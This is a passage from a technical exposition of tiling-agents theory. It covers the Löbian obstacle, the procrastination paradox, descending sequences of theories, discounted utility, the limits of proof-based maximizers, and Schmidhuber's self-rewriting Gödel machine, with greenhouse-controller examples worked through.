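Here E(U | …) is the expected utility in the stated case, and "success" means that A′ behaves as π′ prescribes. If the greenhouse installation succeeds, the night is mild with probability 5/9 and cold with probability 4/9, so the new fallback has an expected utility of about 0.556. The left side is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.556 ≈ 0.52, as before. Soares shows in the same way that his failure term corresponds to the breakdown term in the earlier model.

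If the other numbers in this version stay the same, the parent can accept a chance of failure of up to about 15.6 per cent, because the floor is then at least 0.5. At 30 per cent, the floor drops to about 0.45, and the parent can no longer use the derivation to license the installation. The installation would still be worth about 0.57 because of the schedule for mild nights, so the parent would be rejecting an improvement that it cannot prove.

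Soares's example of a suitable environment is Botworld, a simulated grid where robots move about and build other robots. Each robot's program runs on a processor for a set number of ticks in every time step. He represents the game as a causal graph with nodes for each square at each time, what happens in the square partway through a step, each robot's input, and the state of its processor after each tick. According to Soares, an agent that knows the rules well enough can prove what program will run in the next time step, both on its own processor and on that of a new robot it builds. The two cases have the same form in the graph, since the agent sets the program of a robot node one step later in both. Botworld satisfies the condition neatly because its rules are exact and the agent knows them, which is not true of a greenhouse.

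The causal-graph version does nothing about the soundness condition, so the Löbian obstacle still applies if T′ is the same theory as T.

### The agent that never presses the button

Suppose a designer ignores this and gives both agents one theory T that contains the soundness schema for T itself as axioms. Such a theory exists but is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T proves for every observation that every action is no worse than the successor's fallback, which makes the fallback provably the worst possible policy. The greenhouse controller could switch off the heating in a hard frost and have a valid proof in T that this was acceptable.

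Yudkowsky had described a simpler case, the *procrastination paradox*, which shows the same error without the logical machinery. An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice one step later with its program unchanged. The agent reasons that in the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it may as well wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

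Fallenstein and Soares get this result from their own derivation. Pressing is worth 1, waiting is worth as much as whatever the unchanged agent does next, and the fallback is to press. The value condition then holds by definition. The fallback condition holds because the unchanged agent's fallback is also to press, and pressing later is worth the same as pressing now. The soundness condition is an axiom of T. So T proves that waiting is no worse than pressing, and the verifier lets the agent wait.

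The paradox also arises in consistent systems, so it can't be blamed entirely on the inconsistency of T, which lets T prove everything. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has the paradox in almost the same form. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, describes a version that involves no proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program consults the oracle.

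In the analysis, an endless line of agents is numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent *i* must press the button if the probability that some later agent presses it is below 1. Otherwise, agent *i* may do as it likes. If the oracle gave a probability below 1 to "agent *i* or a later agent presses", the probability that a later agent presses would also be below 1. Agent *i* would then have to press, which would make the statement certain. The oracle must therefore give the statement probability 1 for every *i*. It can still consistently give probability 0 to each individual agent pressing.

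A commenter on that analysis says the mistake is a missing base case. Each agent passes the task to the next, like the steps of a proof by induction, but nobody has shown that any agent ever presses the button. If the chain of successors must end, for example because the universe is finite, the button does get pressed. The finite hierarchy of theories has such an end. An agent that starts at T₇ can prove that waiting is acceptable and hand over to an agent at T₆, but an agent at T₀ has no lower level to hand over to. It finds no proof that it may wait, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Because the agent that starts at T₇ is limited to seven rewrites, it can postpone the press at most seven times.

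Another commenter doubts that the paradox matters, because real agents do not pass a task on forever and many ways of reasoning fail in infinite situations. The reply is that people see at once that the button will get pressed only if somebody presses it, so a formal system that misses this fails to capture how people reason about such cases. The doubt is reasonable for buttons, but the paradox is a fair test of a design meant to license successors without end, since such a design has an infinite chain by construction.

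With an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent passes that test but cannot license its successor. If T and T′ are both ZFC and ZFC is consistent, T cannot prove the soundness condition, and the derivation stops at line 3. The agent cannot justify waiting, so it falls back on pressing the button. For the same reason, it cannot justify even a plainly safe rewrite that keeps its theory. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

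### Trusting only what a calculation could refute

Fallenstein and Soares offer a partial repair that allows an endless chain of rewrites. The parent gives up the full soundness schema and trusts its successor's theory only for statements of the form "for every number *k*, a certain calculation on *k* comes out right". An example is "for every *k*, the AI has not destroyed the world by time *k*", provided that a computer could in principle work out the state of the world at time *k*.

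If a statement of this form is false, some particular *k* is a counterexample, and even simple arithmetic can prove this by calculation. If T′ proves the false statement, it also proves that *k* is a counterexample, so T′ is inconsistent. A parent that can prove the consistency of T′ may therefore believe every statement of this form that T′ proves, and consistency is a much weaker requirement than soundness in general.

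The chain therefore needs an endless series of theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructed one in joint work with Christiano. The theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one more axiom:

> If *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

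(These are not the theories of the earlier hierarchy, and their numbers increase along the chain.) For any particular *n*, Tₙ can check by calculation that *n* does not encode such a proof, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The same trick appears in the earlier series whose first theory falsely proves that set theory is inconsistent, but there it justifies trusting everything the next theory proves. Fallenstein uses it only to prove consistency, and the resulting theories are all sound if ZFC is consistent.

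To show this, he first reasons inside ZFC and supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest *n* encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ has a false condition, so it adds nothing, and Tₙ is just Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Each earlier theory likewise adds the consistency of the next, and the chain reaches T₀ in finitely many steps. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

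Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. So T₀ is consistent. T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that too and would contradict itself, so T₁ is consistent, and the same argument applies to every later theory. Each extra axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound. Each theory is slightly weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot. But from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, so an agent that starts there can pass on its mathematics almost intact.

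### Discounting the future

The meliorizer's target theorem does not generally have the form that this limited trust covers. Fallenstein and Soares give it that form by splitting utility into rewards at successive time steps and giving later steps less weight. Let EU(*o*, *a*, *t*) be the expected reward at step *t*, between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be the weight of that step. The weights must add up to a finite total. The new target theorem is:

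> Σ γₜ · EU(*o*, *a*, *t*) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(*o*, *f*(*o*), *t*)

Both sums run over all future steps, so a finite calculation can bound them but can't give them directly. The action's total is at most its weighted reward up to some step S plus all the weight remaining after S, which is the most that later rewards could add. The fallback's total is at least its weighted reward up to some step S′. The target theorem is equivalent to saying that, for every S and S′, the upper bound for the action is no lower than the lower bound for the fallback. If the rewards, the weights and the total weight are all computable fractions, each of these comparisons is a finite calculation. The target theorem then has the required form, and an agent reasoning in Tₙ can believe it whenever its successor proves it in Tₙ₊₁.

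With discounting, the agent also loses reward by postponing the button press. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the moment it presses. If it waits one step, it earns nothing on that step and at most 1/2 afterwards. Pressing at once earns 3/4 in the first two steps and 1 in total. Comparing 1/2 with 3/4 is enough to refute the claim that waiting is no worse. A sound theory does not prove false inequalities, so the agent cannot prove that claim, and it presses.

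Fallenstein and Soares only outlined this result, for lack of space. They state that it yields a theorem analogous to the undiscounted one, and they call their solutions partial. One drawback is that the agent must care less and less about the distant future. With the weights above, everything after the tenth step counts for less than a thousandth of the total. Slower discounting delays that point, but any weights with a finite total eventually reach it. Fallenstein had suggested a similar restriction on utility for the reflective-oracle version, and a commenter in that discussion asked whether a flourishing civilization that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Someone who answers no should not want an agent with discounted utility.

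It would be better if each theory could prove the next one sound for a wider class of statements, but the class can be widened only so far. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) collects known results on such chains. The class can be extended one stage, to statements of the form "for every *j* there is a *k* for which the calculation comes out right", and a program can still list an endless chain of suitable theories. Pakhomov and Walsh had already proved that this is impossible for statements with one more alternation, "for every *i* there is a *j* such that for every *k* …". No program can list an endless sequence of theories that are all sound for such statements and that each prove the next one sound for them.

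The full soundness condition covers statements with any number of quantifier alternations. So if a program can generate an endless chain of sound theories, those theories cannot all satisfy the condition in the form the undiscounted derivation uses. A designer who wants endless successors has to restrict what they may prove to one another, as the discounted target theorem does, or accept that some of the theories will prove falsehoods. Łełyk and Walsh also study sequences that no program can list, where the answer depends on how the sequence is encoded in arithmetic. An agent that has to write its successor's program could not follow such a sequence.

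## Why requiring proof of optimality blocks the successor

A meliorizer compares each candidate action with a single fallback that its designer chose and can analyse, while a proof-based maximizer has to compare each candidate with every other action available to it. To isolate the effect of this requirement, suppose the parent reasons in T, the successor reasons in a weaker theory T′, and T contains the full soundness schema for T′. The parent can then believe whatever the successor proves, so any remaining difficulty comes from requiring proof of optimality.

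The published claims about this are modest. In section 8 of their 2013 report, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said only that they did not see how to make the proof work for a maximizer. A few months later, in the short workshop note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein remarked that realistic agents usually cannot find the optimal action, much less prove that it is optimal. The abstract of *Vingean Reflection*, which appeared in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), criticizes the expected-utility maximization framework for failing to reflect the Vingean principle, but does not claim that maximizers cannot license successors. A textbook maximizer works out the expected utility of every option, so to evaluate an option that installs a successor, it has to work out what the successor will do.

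Arbital's *Other-izing* comes closest to a direct comparison. It states that satisficers and meliorizers can approve successors of their own kind. Its only point about maximizers is that an agent with limited computing power can't calculate the expected utility of every possible action. None of these works contains an impossibility theorem. The two difficulties below are a reconstruction of where the proof fails.

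### When the successor finds no proof

Suppose the successor observes *o*′ and takes an action *a*′ only if T′ proves that *a*′ is optimal:

> for every available action *b*′, EU′(*o*′, *a*′) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *b*′)

By the soundness schema, the parent can infer that any action the successor takes because it found a proof of optimality is optimal. It cannot infer this about what the successor does when its proof search fails, because a maximizer's default action is optimal only by luck. The meliorizer's derivation covered this case because a fallback is always as good as itself, and the satisficer's covered it by counting the null outcome as acceptable.

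*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* describes an agent that takes a certain action if Peano arithmetic proves that action optimal, and otherwise takes a different action that its designer fixed in advance. The agent's definition does not ensure that the fixed action is a good one.

The parent therefore has to prove that, for every observation, either the default is optimal or the successor will find a proof. Doing so could take most of the work that the parent wanted to hand over. The satisficing parent faced the same requirement until the null outcome removed it.

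Weakening the criterion to "optimal, or the search failed" does not work as "G or N" does for the satisficer. "G or N" describes outcomes, and N is harmless, whereas a failed search has no fixed value. Suppose the successor acts optimally on mild nights but its search fails on cold ones. The value of building it is then an average of the best possible result and a poorer one, so building it is not optimal if the parent could have installed a program that does well on both. A parent that accepted the weakened criterion anyway could license a successor whose search always fails, however bad its default. Requiring the default to be harmless would remove that danger, but the criterion would then guarantee only harmlessness, which a satisficer can already prove.

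### Upper bounds on the alternatives

Suppose the parent has somehow proved that the successor's search always succeeds. It must still prove that building the successor is at least as good as every alternative. This is easy for some alternatives, such as installing a different program on the same machine. After each observation *o*′, the successor's action would be at least as good as whatever action *b*′ the other program would take. Averaging over the observations shows that the other program does no better overall. The parent doesn't need to know anything about the other program, so this step satisfies the Vingean principle.

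Other alternatives don't fit this pattern. The parent could act directly, build a machine with different sensors, or build two machines. It needs an upper bound on the value of each, and upper bounds are harder to prove than lower ones. The parent can show that a machine is worth at least 0.52 by finding one thing the machine can be relied on to do, but to show that it is worth at most 0.52, the parent has to rule out everything better the machine might do. If the machine acts on proofs, the parent may have to prove that the machine will never find a particular proof.

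For example, suppose the parent can build a machine R that searches without a time limit for a proof in T of some sentence φ. There is a prize for finding one, so R is worth 1 if T proves φ and 0 if it does not. The parent's only other option is an action worth 0.6. If T does not prove φ, that action is better, but the parent can't prove that it is.

1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and T can prove this about itself: Prov(0 = 1) → Prov(φ).
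2. So T also proves the contrapositive: if T does not prove φ, then T does not prove 0 = 1.
3. If T could prove "T does not prove φ", it could therefore prove "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot do that.

The argument works for any sentence φ, even 0 = 1. The parent can't prove that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 will fail, so it can't prove that R is worth less than 0.6. A maximizer that has R among its options is stuck, although the right choice is obvious to anyone who believes T is consistent.

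Like the Löbian obstacle, this problem depends on what a theory can prove about itself. But the parent's trust in T′ does not help, because R uses T, and a parent that can write programs can always write one that searches for proofs in its own theory. Satisficers and meliorizers can have R among their options without harm, because they need to prove something about R only if they want to build it.

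If R searches for proofs in the weaker theory T′, step 3 no longer leads to a contradiction, because T proves that T′ is consistent. If T refutes φ, the soundness of T′ implies that T′ does not prove φ. For φ = (0 = 1), the parent can now show that R will find no proof, and so takes the action worth 0.6.

The consistency of T′ is not always enough to show that T′ cannot prove a sentence φ. Some true sentences are provable in T but not in T′, just as Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general statement about Goodstein sequences. If φ is one of these, the parent needs a special argument that T′ cannot prove it. Logicians have found such an argument for the Goodstein statement, but no program can decide, for every sentence, whether a theory like T′ proves it. So a parent that fully trusts T′ can bound some rivals that use T′, but it still cannot bound the ones that use T.

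A time limit on R helps in principle. If R stops after a million steps, a finite calculation determines whether it finds a proof, and T can reproduce that calculation. But the obvious way to do the calculation is to run R for a million steps, and a parent that did this for every rival would be predicting the behaviour it hoped to avoid predicting.

Unlimited computing power would not be enough either. In Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (UDT is updateless decision theory), the agent can consult an imaginary device that reports whether a given sentence has a proof in a formal system S. The agent looks for a provable utility for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest. Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem, where one box contains 1,000,000 only if the agent takes that box alone, and a second box always contains 1,000. S proves that taking only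 the first box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes only the first. But if S proves no value for some action, the instruction is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". The device spares the agent from searching for proofs, but it can't supply a proof that S does not contain.

### The greenhouse with a third option

The greenhouse controller from the previous section illustrates both difficulties. It can prove that installing the new controller is worth at least 0.52, while the true value is 0.67. Its fixed heating is worth 0.5. With only these two options, a proof-based maximizer can license the installation, because 0.52 is more than 0.5.

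Now suppose the greenhouse also has insulating screens, and the parent can prove that closing them is worth exactly 0.6. The parent can choose only one of the three options.

| Option | What the parent can prove | True value | Maximizer | Meliorizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fixed heating | exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | rejects | accepts |
| Close the screens | exactly 0.6 | 0.6 | rejects | accepts |
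| Install the new controller | at least 0.52 | 0.67 | rejects | accepts |

Installing the new controller is the best option, but to accept it the parent would have to prove that it is worth at least 0.6. That would require the new controller to achieve at least 0.76 on mild nights (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6), and the parent can guarantee only 0.6. Neither closing the screens nor the fixed heating is the best option, so a sound theory cannot prove that either one is. The maximizer therefore accepts nothing. If its program switches off the heating when it finds no proof, the plants may freeze even though three acceptable options are available.

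A meliorizer whose fallback is the fixed heating may close the screens or install the new controller, since it can prove that either is worth at least 0.5. Its criterion doesn't require it to choose the better option, so it may get 0.6 when it could have had 0.67.

The maximizer's two failures are different in kind. No amount of computation will prove in a sound theory that closing the screens is best, whereas a proof that installing the controller is best may well exist. With enough time, the parent could run the new controller's suggester on a mild reading and a cold one, discover the good heating schedule, and calculate 0.67, but it would then have predicted the successor's every action.

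The maximizer has the same difficulty even if the new controller is a disappointment. Suppose the suggester never finds a better schedule, so the installation is worth only 0.52 and closing the screens is best. Before closing them, the maximizer must prove that the installation is worth no more than 0.6. It might do this using facts about the plants, by proving that no heating schedule is worth more than 0.76 on a mild night or more than 0.5 on a cold one. Otherwise it must prove that the suggester will fail, which again requires working out what the suggester will do.

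### A finite world in which every comparison is decidable

The argument so far relies on problems that are hard or impossible to decide, so it should be tested in a world without them. The following test is original reasoning, not a published result.

Suppose that there are finitely many observations and physical actions, and that the value of each action after each observation can be computed by a procedure that T and T′ both prove halts. The successor can take only physical actions. It searches the proofs in T′ in order of length until it finds a proof that some action is optimal. Suppose also that waiting carries no penalty and that installing the successor never fails.

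1. For every observation *o*′, a finite list of values has a largest member, so some action is optimal.
2. A finite calculation confirms that this action is optimal. T′ can reproduce any such calculation, so T′ proves it.
3. An exhaustive search reaches every proof eventually, so the successor will find a proof that some action is optimal, and will take that action.
4. By the soundness schema for T′, the action really is optimal.
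5. So no other program on the same machine would do better after any observation, and hence none would do better on average.
6. If the successor can still do anything the parent could have done directly, and with the same result, then no direct action by the parent is better than building the successor.

If these are all the parent's alternatives, it has proved that building the successor is optimal. The proof refers to the successor's actions only with "every" and "some", so a proof-based maximizer can license a successor in this world without predicting what it will do. Requiring proof of optimality therefore does not block licensing in every world.

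In the greenhouse, line 6 would require the new controller to be able to close the screens as well as the old one can. If it can, and the installation never fails, building it is worth at least 0.6. With the original 0.1 chance of a breakdown, which is worth 0.2, the same reasoning guarantees only 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, and the parent can no longer use line 6.

A known ceiling on utility can also make the upper bounds trivial. In the register problem, success is worth 20 and nothing is worth more. Suppose the task is to find two factors, each greater than 1, of a 600-digit number. A computer can often show quickly that such a number is not prime without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if *p* is prime, then *p* divides *a*ᵖ − *a* for every whole number *a*, so a single *a* for which this fails proves that the number is not prime. The parent can then prove that factors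 exist, that a successor which tries every possible divisor will find them, and that the result will be worth 20. Since no alternative can be worth more, building the successor is provably optimal, even though the parent does not know the factors.

In both examples, the agent loses time. The smallest factor of a 600-digit number can have as many as 300 digits. A machine that tried a trillion trillion divisors per second could take around 10²⁷⁶ seconds to reach it, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. If the reward shrinks while the agent waits, exhaustive search is no longer optimal, because a program with a cleverer method would finish sooner. To prove that a successor is the best one to build, the parent would have to prove that no other program finds the factors sooner by a useful amount. Mathematicians have no proof that factoring large numbers is hard for every possible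 program, so the parent lacks an upper bound on how well other programs could do, even though this example involves no search for proofs about proofs.

The derivation also fails if the successor can build machines that search for proofs. Suppose it can either take an action worth 0.6 or build a machine that searches, without a time limit, for a proof of φ in T′. The machine is worth 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't. If T′ does not prove φ, the action worth 0.6 is best. But by the earlier argument, T′ cannot prove that the machine will fail, so it cannot prove that the action worth 0.6 is best. Line 2 then no longer holds, and the exhaustive search never ends.

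In some cases the parent can foresee this. If φ is 0 = 1, then T proves that T′ is consistent and that the machine will therefore find nothing. T also proves Gödel's theorem for T′, so the parent can prove that the successor will never reach the same conclusion and will sit idle forever, even though the parent trusts everything the successor might prove.

Putting a time limit on every machine makes the comparisons decidable again. But if the successor evaluates its options by running them, it needs more time than all of them together. If it considers ten machines, it needs at least ten times the running time of each. After six generations, the first agent needs a million times as much time as the last, and no agent can use this method to license a successor with as much time as it has. The time allowance shrinks with each generation, much as the level of the theory did in the hierarchy. There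 is no general shortcut, because a procedure much faster than the machines it predicts cannot be right about all of them. A machine can run the procedure on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction.

A designer could fix the last generation in advance to avoid evaluating the machines one by one. The last agent can take only physical actions, so the six-line derivation applies to it, and its parent can prove that building it is optimal. The grandparent can then prove that the parent will find that proof, and so on back to the first agent. This works only if agents lose nothing by taking time, handovers remove no options, and each rival machine can choose only from the same physical actions. A prize for finding a proof violates the last condition. Without a last generation, each agent's proof of success depends on its successor's proof, and the chain has no base case, as in the procrastination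 paradox.

### Optimal within a margin

Since exact optimality asks so much, a designer might settle for something close to it. One weaker criterion lets the agent accept *a* if it proves that *a* falls short of the best available action by no more than some margin ε:

> for every available action *b*, EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*b*) − ε

With the three greenhouse options, a margin of 0.08 is enough to license the new controller, because its guaranteed 0.52 is within 0.08 of the screens' 0.6. A successor that is within ε of the best action after every observation is also within ε of the best on average, so the shortfalls don't accumulate in the averaging step.

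The margin has to be much wider when the parent has more options. Suppose it could install any program on the new controller and knows only that no result is worth more than 1. A breakdown still has probability 0.1 and is worth 0.2, so the best program might be worth as much as 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. The successor guarantees 0.52, so the parent now needs a margin of 0.40 to license it. With a margin of 0.42, the parent could also just keep the fixed heating.

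If 0.92 is the best upper bound available, "provably within 0.40 of the best" in practice means "provably worth at least 0.52", which is a satisficer's fixed standard. A narrower margin demands more than a fixed standard only if the parent can prove tighter upper bounds, which was the original difficulty. The successor's default must also be within the margin, unless the parent can prove that the successor's search will succeed.

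### Best among the options examined

The agent could instead compare the candidate only with a short list of options it has examined. If the list contains only the candidate and the fallback, this is the meliorizer's criterion. A longer list rules out candidates that are provably worse than something on it, which seems like an improvement.

But the agent can lose permission to act by examining more options. A greenhouse controller that has considered only the fixed heating and the new controller is allowed to install the new controller. If it then considers the screens, it has to prove that the installation is worth either at least 0.6 or at most 0.6. It can prove neither, so it is stuck like the maximizer. An agent that had never considered the screens would have obtained 0.67.

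If the designer lets the agent drop an option whenever it can't complete a comparison, the remaining options depend on the order in which the agent considers them, and "best among the options examined" no longer describes what it chooses. The meliorizer avoids this by keeping one fixed fallback whose value it can compare with a successor's guaranteed minimum.

### The highest proven lower bound

The most workable of the weaker criteria ranks actions by what the agent can guarantee. The agent spends a fixed time searching for proofs, records the highest lower bound it has proved for each action, and takes the action with the highest bound. In the greenhouse, the bounds are 0.5 for the fixed heating, 0.52 for the new controller and 0.6 for the screens, so the agent closes the screens.

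This criterion requires no upper bounds and no proof that any search will fail. An agent using it can license a successor by the meliorizer's derivation, with its own best guaranteed option as the fallback. The successor's fallback gives the parent a lower bound on the value of building the successor, and if that bound is the highest among the parent's options, the parent builds it. In effect, the agent is a meliorizer that raises its standard each time it proves it can do better.

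However, the agent no longer maximizes expected utility. It prefers the screens at 0.6 to a controller worth 0.67. It would also prefer a plain controller with a guaranteed 0.53 and no chance of more to the ingenious one with a guaranteed 0.52. A design whose merits are easy to prove has an advantage over a better design whose merits are hard to prove, and the second kind may be more useful as a successor.

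Slepnev proposed a related agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent proves theorems of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the utility is *u*" and outputs the action with the highest proven utility. The theorem it acts on must be correct, because the agent makes the premise true by acting. The agent also cannot reach a contradiction by considering actions it won't take. If it did, it could prove an arbitrarily high utility for one of those actions. It would then take that action, which would show that the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent.

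Theorems about actions the agent does not take have no such safeguard, and Fallenstein explains how they can lead it to choose the worse action. Suppose the agent can take 5 or 10 units of utility. If it takes 5, the sentence "if the agent takes 10, the utility is 1" is true, because in ordinary logic a conditional with a false premise is true. An agent that proves this sentence, along with "if the agent takes 5, the utility is 5", will take 5, which makes the misleading sentence true.

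Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that obeys any valid proof that an action is best, and a malicious program that gives it a proof favoring the worse action. Löb's theorem shows how such a proof can exist. Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the utility is 5, and if it takes 10, the utility is 0". Suppose that the program gives the agent a proof of C if there is one, and that the agent then takes 5. The theory can prove that if C is provable, the agent takes 5 and gets 5. The second half of C is then also true, because the agent doesn't take 10. The theory therefore proves Prov(C) → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. The program finds this proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

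This danger is separate from the burden of proving optimality. Fallenstein points out that a meliorizer also faces it if it compares conditionals of this kind, because it needs a statement about an action it will not take. A satisficer needs only a statement about the action it does take. The meliorizer in Fallenstein and Soares avoids the problem by using a function EU(*o*, *a*) that has a value for every action, taken or not. Choosing one action over another does not make a false inequality between two such values true.

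Agents that do reason with conditionals can use a rule that Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe", which he built into the agent with the halting oracle. If the theory proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. A sound theory therefore never proves that the agent will refuse 10, so the argument for C, which depends on that refusal, fails. Ranking actions by their highest proven lower bounds also helps in this example. If the agent keeps searching after proving that 10 would yield 1, it soon finds the simple proof that 10 would yield at least 10. The higher bound replaces the lower one, and the agent takes 10.

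## Gödel machines, whose fallback is to carry on unchanged

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first described in 2003, compares every proposed rewrite of its code with what it would achieve by carrying on unchanged, which includes searching for further rewrites. This test has the same form as a meliorizer's, but the fallback is a proof searcher, so the machine has to prove a limit on what that searcher will achieve.

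### The machine and its target theorem

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes a machine with a single life, divided into time steps. Its initial software consists of a problem solver, which deals with the outside world by any method, however crude, and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs in a theory T. The axioms of T describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, the laws of probability and whatever the designer knows about the environment. Because the axioms cover the software, T can prove statements about what the proof searcher itself will do. Utility is typically the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the machine's life, so time spent searching leaves less time to collect reward.

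The searcher runs short programs that build proofs. They can add axioms or apply rules of inference but cannot write arbitrary lines, so every line of a proof is a theorem. They can also propose a replacement for any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. Shorter programs get a larger share of the running time. Schmidhuber shows that if some program would find a certain kind of proof quickly, the searcher takes longer by at most a constant factor. For a program of 20 instructions drawn from a set of ten, that factor is around 10²⁰. He expects the machine to reduce such factors by rewriting its searcher, provided it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

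The target theorem for a replacement program A concerns a particular time *t* in the near future:

> U(switch to A at time *t*) > U(do not switch at time *t*)

On the right-hand side, the machine keeps its present software and continues to look for other replacements. If the searcher proves the theorem and enough time remains before *t*, the machine hands control to A. Both sides use the machine's present utility function, so the machine cannot adopt a new utility function merely because it would assign higher values.

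### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if T is consistent, any switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for its searcher to produce an alternative. He argues that the value of not switching already includes every replacement the searcher would find later. If waiting led to something better, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it.

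Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and can earn between 0 and 1 at each step. Its present solver earns 0.5 per step. The searcher finds a program A that earns 0.8 per step but does no further searching, so switching is worth 80. If the machine waits ten steps, it will find a program B that earns 0.9 per step. Waiting is worth 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.9 = 86, which is more than 80, so the target theorem for A is false. A machine that compared A only with its present solver would have switched and missed B.

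If A kept a searcher that also found B after ten steps, switching would be worth 10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.9 = 89, and the target theorem would be true. The comparison therefore includes each choice's effect on later rewrites. Schmidhuber gives this answer to readers who ask what stops a good first rewrite from leading to a destructive second one.

But "globally optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because, as Schmidhuber says, the optimality is relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. If the searcher would never find B, waiting is worth less than 80, and the machine may switch to A although a better program exists. The theorem also doesn't specify how often the machine will find a proof, so a machine that never rewrites itself satisfies it trivially.

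Assuming that T is consistent is not enough in general, because the argument treats a proven target theorem as true and a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. This happened in the descending series whose first theory proves that set theory is inconsistent. Consistency is enough if T can settle the comparison by a finite calculation, because T would then prove the correct answer, and proving a false one as well would make it inconsistent. Otherwise the theorem needs the stronger assumption that every target theorem T proves is true.

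### Putting a ceiling on the searcher

To accept A, the machine needs a lower bound on the value of switching and an upper bound on the value of waiting. In the example, waiting earns 0.5 in the next step and at most 1 in each of the other 99, so at most 99.5 in total. If the machine has no tighter upper bound, it can accept a replacement only by proving that the replacement averages more than 0.995 per step. A program that earns 0.8 per step fails this test, even if the searcher would never have found anything better.

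A proof-based maximizer has the same burden when it must prove upper bounds, but over a wider range. The Gödel machine can ignore programs that its searcher would never adopt, but it first has to prove which programs those are.

Some cases are easy. If the machine can prove that its searcher needs at least 50 more steps to process any other candidate, waiting is worth at most 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 1 = 75, and a program worth 80 passes. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A machine in a long, unrewarded set-up phase can prove that it should start pressing at once, because no later discovery could make up for the lost steps.

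The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either exactly. Schmidhuber suggests that this may be easy when a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, because installing it takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime.

### The possibility that the theory is inconsistent

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine also has difficulty bounding its searcher. In their terms, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to rewrite itself into another such agent, which has the same kind of fallback, and so on. Taking no action counts as rewriting itself into an identical machine.

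1. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including the target theorem for the best program the machine could adopt.
2. If the suggester happens to produce that proof, the verifier will accept it, and the unchanged machine will adopt the best program.
3. T cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot exclude this possibility.
4. The machine therefore cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback.

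An inconsistent verifier could just as well approve a disastrous program, but that does not help the machine find the proof it needs. The proof must cover every case, so a single favourable case that the machine cannot exclude blocks it, however improbable.

Line 4 is too strong as a general claim. The lever is a counterexample, because even the best program loses reward if the machine adopts it one step late. The step in line 3 from T to a particular suggester is also hasty. An inconsistency matters only if this suggester uses it within the machine's lifetime. A finite calculation could settle whether it will, but the obvious one is to run the suggester for that long, which uses up the time the machine was meant to save. Fallenstein and Soares conclude only that their licensing proof does not carry over to Gödel machines. They do not prove that such a machine never rewrites itself.

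The argument, however, casts doubt on Schmidhuber's example of the faster proof searcher. If T contains a contradiction that the old searcher would not reach within its lifetime, a searcher twice as fast might reach it and adopt a terrible program. The machine must also rule this out to prove that the speed-up is an improvement.

Suppose the designer changes the fallback so that a machine reasoning in T₇ would continue in T₆. T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, so the machine can exclude the case in line 2. To establish an upper bound, it still has to prove that a sound searcher will not find a better program later. In the numerical example, B is a real improvement, and the searcher can find it without any inconsistency in its theory.

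### A fixed fallback, or "no worse"

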